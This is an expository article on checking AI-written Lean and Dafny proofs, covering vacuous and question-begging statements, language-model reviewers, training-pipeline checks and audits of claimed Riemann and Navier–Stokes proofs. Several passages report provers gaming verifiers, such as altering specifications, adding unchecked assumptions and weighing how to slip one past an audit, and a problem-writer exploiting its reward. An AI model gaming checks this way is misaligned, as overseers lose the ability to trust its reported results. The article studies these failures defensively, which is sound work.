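Some recent projects make their assumptions easy to find. *Learn then Bet* (2026), a statistics paper, prints each of its assumptions beside the Lean version and separates them from Lean's three logical axioms. Comparator then checks the proofs, so a reader has to review only the assumptions, definitions and conclusions. A formalization of the Seiberg–Witten solution, a result in quantum field theory, states its physical assumptions as explicit conditions labelled H0 to H7. According to the project's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the remaining non-standard axioms are named pieces of classical mathematics, and the project lists them for each theorem.

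*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that lets researchers remove such assumptions over time. When a paper cites a result without proving it, the Lean version can assume it at first. The system later proposes to prove the result, and if the paper's author agrees, the proof replaces the assumption. Lean checks that the paper's statements stay exactly the same.

### The 2025 Yang–Mills submission

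In July 2025, a newcomer to the Lean forum asked for feedback on a formal proof of "Yang–Mills existence and mass gap" (*New Member*, 2025). Solving this Millennium Prize problem requires rigorously constructing a kind of quantum field theory and proving that its lowest excitation has positive energy. The newcomer said that the 9,250 lines of Lean, written with several AI models, contained no axioms and no `sorry`, and that the proof reduced the problem to four constants from the newcomer's own axiomatic framework for physics. If both claims were true, the framework's assumptions had to enter somewhere other than an `axiom` line.

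The reviewers found serious faults before anyone traced those assumptions. Eric Wieser reported that the project didn't build. Damiano Testa noticed that it used `native_decide`, and warned that a result depending on the axiom this adds would be hard to distinguish from one with a `sorry`.

Fred Rajasekaran looked at a theorem called `OS_to_Wightman`, which was supposed to carry out a known reconstruction that turns a theory satisfying the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms into one satisfying the Wightman axioms. The theorem took the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms as a hypothesis, so they would not appear in a list of Lean axioms, but its proof never used them. The proof built a "Wightman theory" with an empty list of fields and entered `trivial` as the proof of two of the physical conditions. The theorem concluded only that such an object exists and that `True` holds. Rajasekaran objected that the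 proof didn't mention analytic continuation, the usual method for this step.

No reviewer said that a structure contained the conclusion. The code Rajasekaran quoted has nearly the opposite fault, because `trivial` proves only `True`, so those two conditions required nothing. Unfolding the structure exposes this fault too. The main theorem also needs unfolding. In the version printed in the post, the mass-gap condition is `has_mass_gap Δ`, which includes the number Δ but neither the field nor the space it is supposed to describe. A reader would have to open the definition to find out whether it has anything to do with Yang–Mills theory.

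### Review by language models

A project with thousands of statements needs a cheaper first review than experts can provide. The simplest option is to show a language model the source claim and the Lean statement together and ask whether they match. But a model that knows what the statement should mean may overlook what it does mean. Back-translation reduces this risk by dividing the task:

1. One model reads the Lean statement and its definitions, without the comments or the source claim, and writes the statement in ordinary language.
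2. Another model compares this version with the source claim.

The back-translation of variant C would begin "if n² + n + 41 is prime", and that of variant D "for every n below 40", so the extra condition is easy to spot in both. With `EulerIndex`, the condition is easy to spot only if the translation describes what the structure contains instead of just repeating its name.

claimcheck applies this method to programs in Dafny. Midspiral, which makes tools for verifying AI-written code, announced it in February 2026. fernanda, in *New open tool*, the announcement, calls the problem the "intent gap", between the guarantee a proof gives and the one its author wanted. The makers tested it on 36 pairs of requirements and theorems, eight of which they had deliberately made wrong, for example by narrowing the theorem's scope. Socket's *claimcheck* page reports these results:

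| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Separate models translate and compare | 104 of 108 (three runs) |
| One model does both in a single prompt | 31 of 36 |
| Claude Code, with everything visible at once | 25 of 36 |

Accepting every pair would have given 28 correct verdicts out of 36, so Claude Code did worse by this measure than no review. The figures don't separate wrong theorems that passed from good ones that the tool rejected. If all four errors in the top row were wrong theorems that passed, the method would have accepted one in six of the wrong theorems. The methods also used different models and prompts, so hiding the requirement may not explain the whole difference.

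Mei and Douglas combine back-translation with a direct comparison by GPT-5.5, the goal-replacement and trivial-proof checks, and a numerical check that evaluates formulas at sample points. A statement passes only if none of these raises an objection. They compared this combination with a single GPT-5.5 judge on three collections:

| Collection | Wrong among accepted, combined | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Correct statements flagged, combined | Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 |
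|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 14.7% | 8.0% |

On the special functions, the combination let through 23 fewer wrong statements but sent 50 more correct ones for further review. That trade may be worth making for a permanent library but not for a quick experiment. The combination also costs about 30 cents per statement, compared with about 4 cents for the single judge.

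The special-functions result makes the combination look better than it is, because the collection includes 100 statements from the project's own error log, 76 of which correspond to errors that the numerical or vacuity check had found. Without the error log and five library entries that reviewers had rejected, 184 wrong statements remain, of which the combination missed 5 and GPT-5.5 missed 8. Each missed two of 17 historical errors from the project. The gains on the other two collections are more convincing, because other researchers assembled and labelled those collections.

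The share of accepted statements that are wrong also depends on how many were wrong to begin with, which was 61% in this collection. If only 10% were wrong and the checks performed just as well as they did here, about 0.3% of the statements accepted by the combination would be wrong, compared with 1.3% of those accepted by the single judge.

None of these figures measures question-begging in particular. Mei and Douglas planted errors of eight main types, including impossible hypotheses and wrong quantifiers, but not hypotheses that state the conclusion. Their numerical check can't detect variants C and D because it samples only cases that satisfy the hypotheses, and the conclusion is true in all of those.

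*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that checks whether a Lean project contains the results of a given paper. For each definition or theorem in the paper, a program finds up to 20 candidate Lean statements, and a language model judges whether any of them is equivalent. A separate program follows the dependencies to check whether the proof contains a `sorry`. The language model isn't given the result of this check, so it can't mislabel an unfinished proof as complete.

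On 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail assigned the right status to 91.8% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. With Gemini, 17.9% of LeanTrail's "Formalized" labels were wrong. With GPT-6 Sol, none were, but LeanTrail identified only 52.4% of the formalized items, compared with 85.7% with Gemini. GPT-6 Sol rejected some over immaterial differences, such as a rounded threshold. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized, and each was judged in three runs, so the 52.4% represents 11 correct verdicts out of 21.

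One mismatch in the test set comes from the order of the variables, not from an added hypothesis. A theorem about arithmetic progressions requires a single constant that works in every case. The Lean version introduces the constant after the other variables, so it can differ from case to case, which makes the theorem weaker.

LeanTrail's proof check looks only for `sorry`, so it would count variant A as complete. The model has to detect the extra hypotheses in variants B, C and D.

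A model judging a translation can miss a change in meaning even when the translating model has stated it. In one logic puzzle that Kim and colleagues used, the conclusion concerned "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores and noted the reinterpretation in its reasoning. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, missed the change. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a translation is faithful, and Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm each "Formalized" verdict before anyone relies on it.

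## Using the checks in training and in automated pipelines

Nobody can review every proof when a prover makes a million attempts overnight. Whoever runs an unattended pipeline must decide what order to run the checks in and which checks affect the prover's reward. The order depends mostly on how much compute each check takes. The reward is harder to choose, because training against a check also selects for proofs that cheat in ways the check misses.

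### Which checks to run, and when

Training runs and automated pipelines should compare the statement each attempt proves with the locked target statement, and the axioms it uses with the list of permitted axioms. Both checks are fast and require no judgement. An attempt that fails either check should count as a failed proof, even if Lean accepts it.

The other automatic checks can wait until a proof passes, and goal replacement needs a finished proof. A search for a model depends only on the statement, so one search covers every attempt to prove it. In training, it's better to run this search before the prover starts, or the prover may receive thousands of rewards for vacuous proofs before anyone notices. A person should look at every alarm, every statement for which the search found no model, and every result that somebody plans to announce.

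Time limits affect these checks differently. If Lean runs out of time on a proof, the proof fails, which is safe. A contradiction search that runs out of time is inconclusive, so the pipeline shouldn't record a pass. If a model search runs out of time, the statement stays on the review list.

A model search can still succeed on a useless, degenerate case. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give their language-model reviewer an example of contradictory premises in which a list a₀, …, aₙ is strictly increasing but its last entry equals its first. As written in Lean, these premises have a model when n = 0, because the list then has only one entry. A pipeline should therefore ask for a nondegenerate model, here one with n ≥ 1.

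Contradiction tests should skip the subgoals inside a proof, since ordinary proofs by cases produce many subgoals with contradictory hypotheses. Such subgoals can be proved in one step. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) prompts a model to look for them, but wrongly gives the hypotheses n = 0 and n = 1 as an example that makes a goal unprovable.

It also helps to submit known cheats before each run and confirm that the pipeline rejects them. The four variants are a good start. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists another, the `#exit` command, which makes Lean ignore the rest of the file.

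### An illustrative budget

Suppose language models translate 10,000 problems into Lean, and a prover makes 100 attempts at each. The checker accepts proofs of 3,000 theorems. Because of translation errors, 100 of these theorems have contradictory hypotheses and another 100 have a question-begging hypothesis. The other 2,800 are sound. All the numbers in this example are invented except comparator's 20 seconds, which is Böving's figure, and the 30 cents, which is what Mei and Douglas paid for their combined language-model review.

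| Check | Runs on | Cost each | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast comparison of statement and axioms | 1,000,000 attempts | 0.2 seconds | 56 hours | Leaves 3,000 proved theorems |
| Comparator | 3,000 proofs | 20 seconds | 17 hours | Confirms all 3,000 |
| Goal replacement | 3,000 proofs | 10 seconds | 8 hours | Flags 60 contradictory theorems and 15 sound ones |
| Model search | The 2,925 not yet flagged | 2 minutes | 98 hours | Finds no model for 40 contradictory, 10 question-begging and 185 sound theorems |
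| Language-model review | The 2,690 with a model | 30 cents | $807 | Flags 60 question-begging theorems and 520 sound ones |
| Human review | The 890 flagged or without a model | 15 minutes | 223 hours | Finds 170 faulty theorems, if the reviewer makes no mistakes |

The share of faulty theorems falls from 6.7% to about 1.1%, and the 30 that remain are all question-begging. Human time is the main resource used, and about four-fifths of it goes to false alarms. Dropping the language-model review would save 145 of the 223 hours but leave 90 faulty theorems, or 3.1%.

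The order matters because running the model search on every attempt would take about 33,000 hours. Running it once on each of the 10,000 statements beforehand would take 333 hours, which is worthwhile in training.

Checking every attempt is practical in training too. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs with proofs in Dafny and in Nagini, a verifier for Python. For their largest model, one training step on the Dafny tasks took about an hour. Updating the model took just over half of that time and generating attempts took about a third. All the verification and scoring fit into the remainder.

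### When a check becomes part of the reward

Ma and colleagues audit each submission and give the audit priority over the verifier. The audit compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause, and checks for constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof, such as unchecked assumptions. The reward is the weighted fraction of the required facts that the submission proves, plus a bonus for a complete, honest proof or minus a penalty for a failed audit.

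| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

Early in training, 10% to 45% of submissions on the Dafny tasks failed the audit, depending on model size. The rate fell in every run, to nearly zero for the largest model.

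A falling rate could mean that the model has stopped cheating or that it has learned to cheat in ways the audit misses. For altered specifications, it is much more likely that the model has stopped, because the audit compares the specification with the correct text and any change of meaning should show up. The search for forbidden constructs is weaker, since it finds only what is on its list. In one episode, the model worked out that no program could meet the specification and added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier accepted the program. The audit penalised this, and in the next turn the model considered whether a differently phrased assumption would get past the check.

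Rewarding a prover for passing the goal replacement check would be risky. Suppose the check catches 60 of every 100 vacuous proofs and misses the 40 that begin with a `show` line. Only those 40 earn a reward. If training makes the missed kind eight times as common and leaves the caught kind unchanged, the check catches 60 out of 380, or 16%. If training also makes the caught kind rarer, the check flags fewer proofs and the prover appears to be improving.

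A system that writes its own hypotheses can exploit a time limit in the same way. If the pipeline searches for contradictions for 60 seconds, the system earns the full reward for hypotheses whose contradiction takes two minutes to find. Raising the limit only selects for contradictions that take longer to find.

The reward should therefore include the exact comparisons, which leave little to exploit apart from bugs. Goal replacement, contradiction searches and language-model reviews are better kept for monitoring. But the prover then keeps earning rewards for exploiting a faulty statement until someone notices the alarm and fixes the statement. The monitoring checks also lose some of their independence whenever people act on the results. A team that discards every version of a model that sets off an alarm is still selecting for models that don't set it off, though more slowly than if the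 check were part of the reward.

A check that is hidden from the model can still be part of its reward. Ma and colleagues train a model to supply missing proofs for finished programs. They take intermediate facts from a reference proof and test whether the model's own proof establishes them. The model never sees these "hidden probes", but they count towards its score, so training still favours proofs that pass them.

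A probe can also end up assuming the fact it is meant to test. This happened when the researchers added each fact to the program as a loop invariant, a condition that must hold every time a loop repeats. A verifier may assume a loop's invariants while checking that the loop preserves them, so it could use the added fact in that fact's own proof. Programs with only trivial annotations passed most of these probes. When the researchers inserted each fact as a separate assertion instead, such programs passed only about a third as many.

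The most reliable safeguard is to have someone other than the prover write the target statement, provided that person isn't rewarded for the prover's success. It is also the slowest safeguard. Browning and colleagues, for example, spent ten months on 50 papers.

### The May 2025 discussion

Shortly after Lean users discovered the faults in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs, the developer of SafeVerify asked how to make training robust to a faulty checker. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) argued that a prover will eventually find any flaw in the program that rewards it, and that better checkers would help but would lead to a constant arms race.

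One proposal was to add statements known to be false, called canaries, to the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker must be faulty. A variant adds both a statement and its negation and looks for a proof of each. GasStationManager worried that throwing away the models caught this way might leave models that had evolved to avoid canaries. Jason Rute objected that a language model may not try to prove a blatantly false statement, so the canaries would have to be less obviously false.

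The other proposal was to train a second language model to judge proofs by informal reasoning, without access to Lean. Its reward would come from a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest reward on average when the model reports its true confidence. But applying the rule requires knowing which proofs are valid, and the easiest source of that information is the checker under suspicion.

Rute questioned whether flaws were inevitable, arguing that a small, heavily inspected program that checked the axioms and compared the statements would leave little to attack. Rute suggested using a fast checker during training and a more rigorous one for final results, and occasionally running rigorous checks during training to find bugs in the fast one. Comparator is now the rigorous checker. Rute expected few further problems unless somebody found a real bug in the kernel, as happened in July 2026.

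GasStationManager agreed that better checkers were needed, but said that some users also have to trust Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. The more serious objection was that training rewards a model for breaking the checker without alerting anyone. Canaries address this problem directly, and they use few enough resources to run alongside a better checker.

A small trial of the second proposal gave mixed results. GasStationManager showed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the faulty miniF2F proof that used `apply?`, and both identified that line as a gap. But Thomas Zhu noticed that o3 had reported errors that didn't exist and that Opus 4 had missed real ones, including a division that Lean rounds down to a whole number. Both models then rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow its chained tactics. They did better on a few other proofs. Much stronger models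 exist now, but a judge like this still needs testing on valid proofs as well as faulty ones.

### Disproofs and reports of failure

A prover rewarded only for proofs cannot honestly earn a reward on a false statement. Accepting disproofs as well gives it a legitimate way to do so. *h1* (2026), which describes a Lean prover, includes a system prompt that lets the model prove or disprove each target. The prompt warns that "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" is a fallacy, and asks for a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation. Lean's kernel checks the disproof, so an unfounded one wastes effort and earns no reward.

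The form of the negation matters. For a theorem that every x satisfying H also satisfies C, there are two candidates:

- The whole theorem is false, so some x satisfies H but not C. This is the form *h1* prefers.
- The opposite conclusion always holds, so every x satisfying H fails to satisfy C.

| Statement | Theorem provable? | "Some x fails" provable? | "Every x fails" provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
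| Original claim | No | Yes, at n = 40 | No, because n = 0 gives a prime |
| Variant B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Variants C and D | Yes | No | No |

Only the "some x fails" form should earn credit as a disproof. If a prover finds both a proof of the theorem and a disproof in this form, the axioms are contradictory or the checker is faulty. The "every x fails" form is useful as a test for vacuous theorems, because if both it and the theorem have proofs, no x can satisfy H.

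Searching for both a proof and a disproof can double the compute needed, and the search for a disproof is wasted if the statement is true. A pipeline can limit the extra compute by spending, say, a tenth of its attempts on the negation. It should also send each disproof back to whoever wrote the statement, since many will only reveal translation errors.

Honest reports of failure are harder to reward, because nobody can check that a model tried. Early in training, most submissions score close to zero, so a model loses almost nothing by giving up. Ma and colleagues found that without a penalty for submitting nothing, models did so more and more often over the first twenty steps. Their penalty of 1.5 fixes this, but it also makes submitting nothing score worse than altering the specification. A stuck model does best by submitting an honest partial proof, which never scores below zero before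 small deductions for wasted turns. To encourage explicit reports of failure, a pipeline should score them below a genuine partial proof but above any form of cheating.

A report is more useful if it explains the failure. When a prover fails, Maestro (Li et al.) requires it to describe what it tried, which facts it lacked, and whether the problem is in one lemma or in the whole plan.

### Systems that write their own tasks

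In self-play, one model writes problems and another learns by solving them, so nobody has reviewed the target statements. An impossible problem wastes computing time, but a vacuous one is worse because the solver is rewarded for proving it. Most published filters are better at removing impossible problems than vacuous ones.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trained a model this way using Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One model writes specifications (preconditions on a program's input and postconditions on its output). Another writes programs to meet them and trains only on those that Verus accepts. Without that check, the share of problems solved on the first try on the main benchmark fell from 65.6% to 31.8%.

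The specifications go through a filter as well. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications compiled, and attempting the rest would have required 2.1 times as much computation for no gain in performance. To test a specification before any program exists, Wilf and colleagues attach a dummy program containing `assume(false)` and tell Verus not to check it. They describe this as a test of logical consistency too, but a contradictory specification would pass it. Here is one in Dafny:

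```dafny
method Next(x: int) returns (y: int)
  requires x < 0 && x > 0
  ensures y > x
{
  y := x - 1;
}
```

The program should return a number larger than x, but it returns a smaller one. Dafny accepts it because no x satisfies the precondition, which a smoke test would reveal.

Triviality filters can catch shallow contradictions, but a pipeline may still train on the conjectures they catch. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes a system that tries to prove each new conjecture with `aesop`, a general proof-search tactic. The system keeps the conjectures that `aesop` can prove as training problems for reinforcement learning, so a vacuous one could still earn the solver a reward.

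Rewarding hard problems can also reward problems whose assumptions contradict each other in ways that are difficult to spot. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a problem-writer and a solver in Lean. The solver makes eight attempts at each problem. The problem-writer gets no reward if all eight fail or if the problem is among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, its reward is higher when fewer attempts succeed. A problem with an obvious contradiction would usually be too easy to earn a reward, but one whose contradiction the solver finds in only one of eight attempts would earn the maximum, 7/8, the same as a hard theorem with consistent assumptions.

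Bailey and colleagues found that the problem-writer exploited this reward, though they didn't measure contradictions. Over a long run, more than 80% of its problems came to have conclusions of the form "this or that or that", compared with less than 10% of the original problems. They then added a third model, the Guide, which scores each problem on whether it is relevant, has a simple conclusion and has no redundant premises. With the Guide, the share of such conclusions stayed close to that of the original problems.

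The effect on the solver was smaller. Extrapolating from the training curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that it would eventually solve 67.1% of the target problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and this one is only 1.6. GPT-5 mini had also filtered the target problems, removing those it judged impossible because of translation errors and leaving 3,323 of 5,000. This filter wasn't designed to remove vacuous problems, because they can be proved.

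Weak specifications cause similar trouble even when the solver can't change them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a model on programming problems that others had translated into Dafny. The reward was 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that only compiled. A check rejected programs that altered the specification or used constructs such as `assume false`. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which appeared to show rapid progress.

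Some of the gain came from specifications that were too weak. One problem about packing cowbells required only that the answer be at least 0, so the model returned 0. Another contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan inspected the outputs for only five problems at each checkpoint, so it's not clear how much of the gain was real.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection for difficulty, faithfulness and leaked answers, and kept 1,149 of 2,334 problems. On these, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter made the reward more meaningful but also rarer, which slows training. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and learns nothing if all of them get the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and success is all that counts, the chance of a useful group is

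1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 99% when p is one half, but 8% when p is 1%. A later version let the model see Dafny's error messages and try up to four times, and it verified 31.1% of the held-out problems. It also used a much larger model, so the improvement doesn't show how much the error messages helped.

Training can also reward a model for writing precise specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model that writes specifications for existing Dafny programs. Its reward favours specifications that assume as little as possible about the input and guarantee as much as possible about the output, at least matching a reference specification. An impossible precondition or an empty guarantee would fail the comparison with the reference. However, the method needs a trusted reference for every program, which a system that invents its own tasks doesn't have.

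## Three audits of AI-produced proofs

A training pipeline can check every attempt a prover makes, but outsiders usually get only the finished code. In autumn 2026 they had to judge three large projects from the code alone: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and a campaign to multiply whole numbers faster.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

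The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof made with the company's model Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that it has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, called modules in Lean. No paper came with it. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge chose not to publish it.

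Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had explained on the Xena blog how to judge AI-written Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the post as four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

People can get the first question wrong even when nobody has cheated. Xena counts 290 OpenAI results from October 2026 that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

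Answering the second question can require a computer with a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He would not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, which it did on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

### What the checks ruled out

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the Riemann proof on the day of its release, with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code, and published the results as they came in. By 22:05 UTC that evening, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, could report the following:

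| Check | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Code that never produces the theorem, as in DeepSeek's faulty proofs |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones | Added axioms and unfinished proofs, as in variant A |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte | A doctored library |
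| Compare the five theorems with a separate challenge file | Passed in con-leche; comparator's statement and axiom checks had also passed, but its kernel runs were unfinished | Added hypotheses and altered definitions, as in variants B, C and D |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted | Theorems that the code slipped into Lean without a kernel check |
| Recheck the proof with independent kernels | Accepted by nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | A bug in a single kernel |

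The kernel replay was important because, as Maier notes, some of the code skips Lean's usual front-end checks and relies on the kernel alone.

Some checkers at first neither accepted nor rejected the proof. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported that kind and accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A script that treated every result other than "accepted" as a rejection would have raised a false alarm.

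*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate compilation, axiom list, kernel replay and nanoda run at the University of Waterloo, all without errors. Volunteers also built the code in a sandbox and, according to Maier, got exactly the same exported proof.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof and answered Buzzard's four questions in turn:

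1. The statement is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers had accepted the exported proof, including the verified kernels con-leche and con-ron.

The fourth answer also mentions Lean's official kernel. Maier says that kernel still hadn't finished checking the exported proof the next morning, so the joint statement may have come slightly before the checks were complete. This made little difference, because the same kernel had already accepted every module separately.

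The main theorem has no hypotheses, and as with any fully checked proof, only the statement and its definitions needed auditing. The proof that con-leche checked contains 1,468,418 declarations. The challenge file and everything it depends on contain 51,692, about 3.5% as many. All of these except the five statements come from Mathlib and the libraries it depends on.

### Reading the statement

A person still had to read the statement. Mathlib's short definition, which Sutherland reproduces, uses the name `riemannZeta` for the zeta function. The statement is that for every complex number s, if s is a zero of the zeta function, is not a trivial zero, and is not 1, then its real part is 1/2. The source claim allows all three conditions. Without the second, the statement would be false at s = −2. The third excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics, although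 Lean has to assign it one. The zero near 1/2 + 14.13i satisfies all three conditions, so they are consistent.

None of the checks in the table can establish that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. If its definition described a function with no zeros, the theorem would be vacuous and every check would still pass. The Lean community guidelines warn that it's easy to give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to a complicated statement that means something else. In this case, Mathlib's definition existed before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adapt it to suit the proof. Community members also reread the definitions.

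Four more theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... Their statements needed closer reading because they came with the release. If the challenge file copies a statement from the submission, the comparison shows only that the copy is accurate.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. They need this restriction, which could look like a loophole, because some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. Including those zeros would have made the statements false and therefore impossible to prove. As with the classification of finite simple groups, a successful proof can't reveal that a statement is too weak, so reviewers should look mainly for conditions that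 exclude too many cases.

### A condition that is always true

In one published objection, a critic named Nielsen traced the main theorem back through the code and found that a condition named `anyGeometry` is simply `True`. Nielsen concluded that the code proves only a tautology.

Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, tested this objection. Schiller built the code, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine, and found 1,478,219 names that the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Nielsen was right about the facts, since these names include `anyGeometry` but not the more meaningful condition `geoOf`.

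But the conclusion doesn't follow. A small example, adapted from one of Schiller's, shows why:

```lean
structure Certificate (n : ℕ) where
  geometry : True
  factors : n = 41 * 41

def witness : Certificate 1681 := ⟨trivial, rfl⟩

theorem square : 1681 = 41 * 41 := witness.factors
```

The field `geometry` imposes no condition and adds nothing to the proof, but the theorem is still true because its proof uses the other field. Schiller found that the Riemann code creates the proof of the `True` condition once and then copies it from place to place. No later step seems to extract information from it. Schiller doesn't claim that it could be removed, but the theorem's validity doesn't depend on whether it could.

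A definition that equals `True` is harmful if the theorem's statement relies on it, as in the Yang–Mills submission. The Riemann proof uses such a definition only in its argument, not in the theorem's statement, so the definition may confuse readers but can't weaken the conclusion.

### Navier–Stokes: a true theorem and a different text

Torres points out that the Riemann proof had no written version to compare the Lean code with. Partial accounts have since appeared, including Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, which reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright. The Lean theorem doesn't depend on the guide or show that it is correct.

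The same distinction is central to a dispute about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions to these equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that they stop being smooth after a finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) observed that mathematicians were starting to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Readers may then assume that a passed check also covers the written version.

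Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a valid Lean version of a written proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In their simplest example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The written proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting valid proof, even though the written proof was still wrong.

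In OpenAI's paper, they examined a lemma about a smooth function F on a torus, which here means a function of two variables that repeats in both directions. N is the derivative in a certain fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the function with average 0 whose N-derivative is F. (F must also have average 0.) Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions of the bound are:

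paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K depend on m but not on F. The Lean version needs control of one more derivative, for the following reason:

1. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If the derivatives of F up to order r are bounded, the size of wave k shrinks at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ʳ.
2. Undoing N can enlarge wave k by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by about (1 + |k|)ᵐ.
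3. With r = m + 4, the terms of the sum still shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, any power above 2 gives a finite sum, so four extra derivatives are enough.
4. The Lean proof instead reuses a general lemma that asks for four derivatives more than m + 1. That makes m + 5, and the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴.

The Lean lemma is therefore weaker than the paper's. But because F is smooth, it has derivatives of every order, so the change doesn't exclude any function. Steps 1 to 3 suggest that the paper's bound is right, although the Lean lemma doesn't establish it.

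The second mismatch is larger, because both the bound and its proof changed. The bound is part of an argument that two solutions of the equations must be equal. R is the radius of the region considered, B measures the difference between the two velocities there, and A measures the gradient of that difference.

paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]

Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

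The last terms agree, but A appears only in the Lean version. The paper cites a known theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof instead uses an inequality that involves the gradient. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the Lean theorem. OpenAI used the statement from Formal Conjectures, which protects against added hypotheses in the final result, and that statement includes no helper lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, only that it needs the same peer review as any other paper.

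OpenAI says its repository contains formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. A changed lemma makes this description false only if "results" means every numbered lemma rather than just the main theorems. Either way, anyone who wants to reuse the lemma can't cite Lean as having checked the four-derivative bound.

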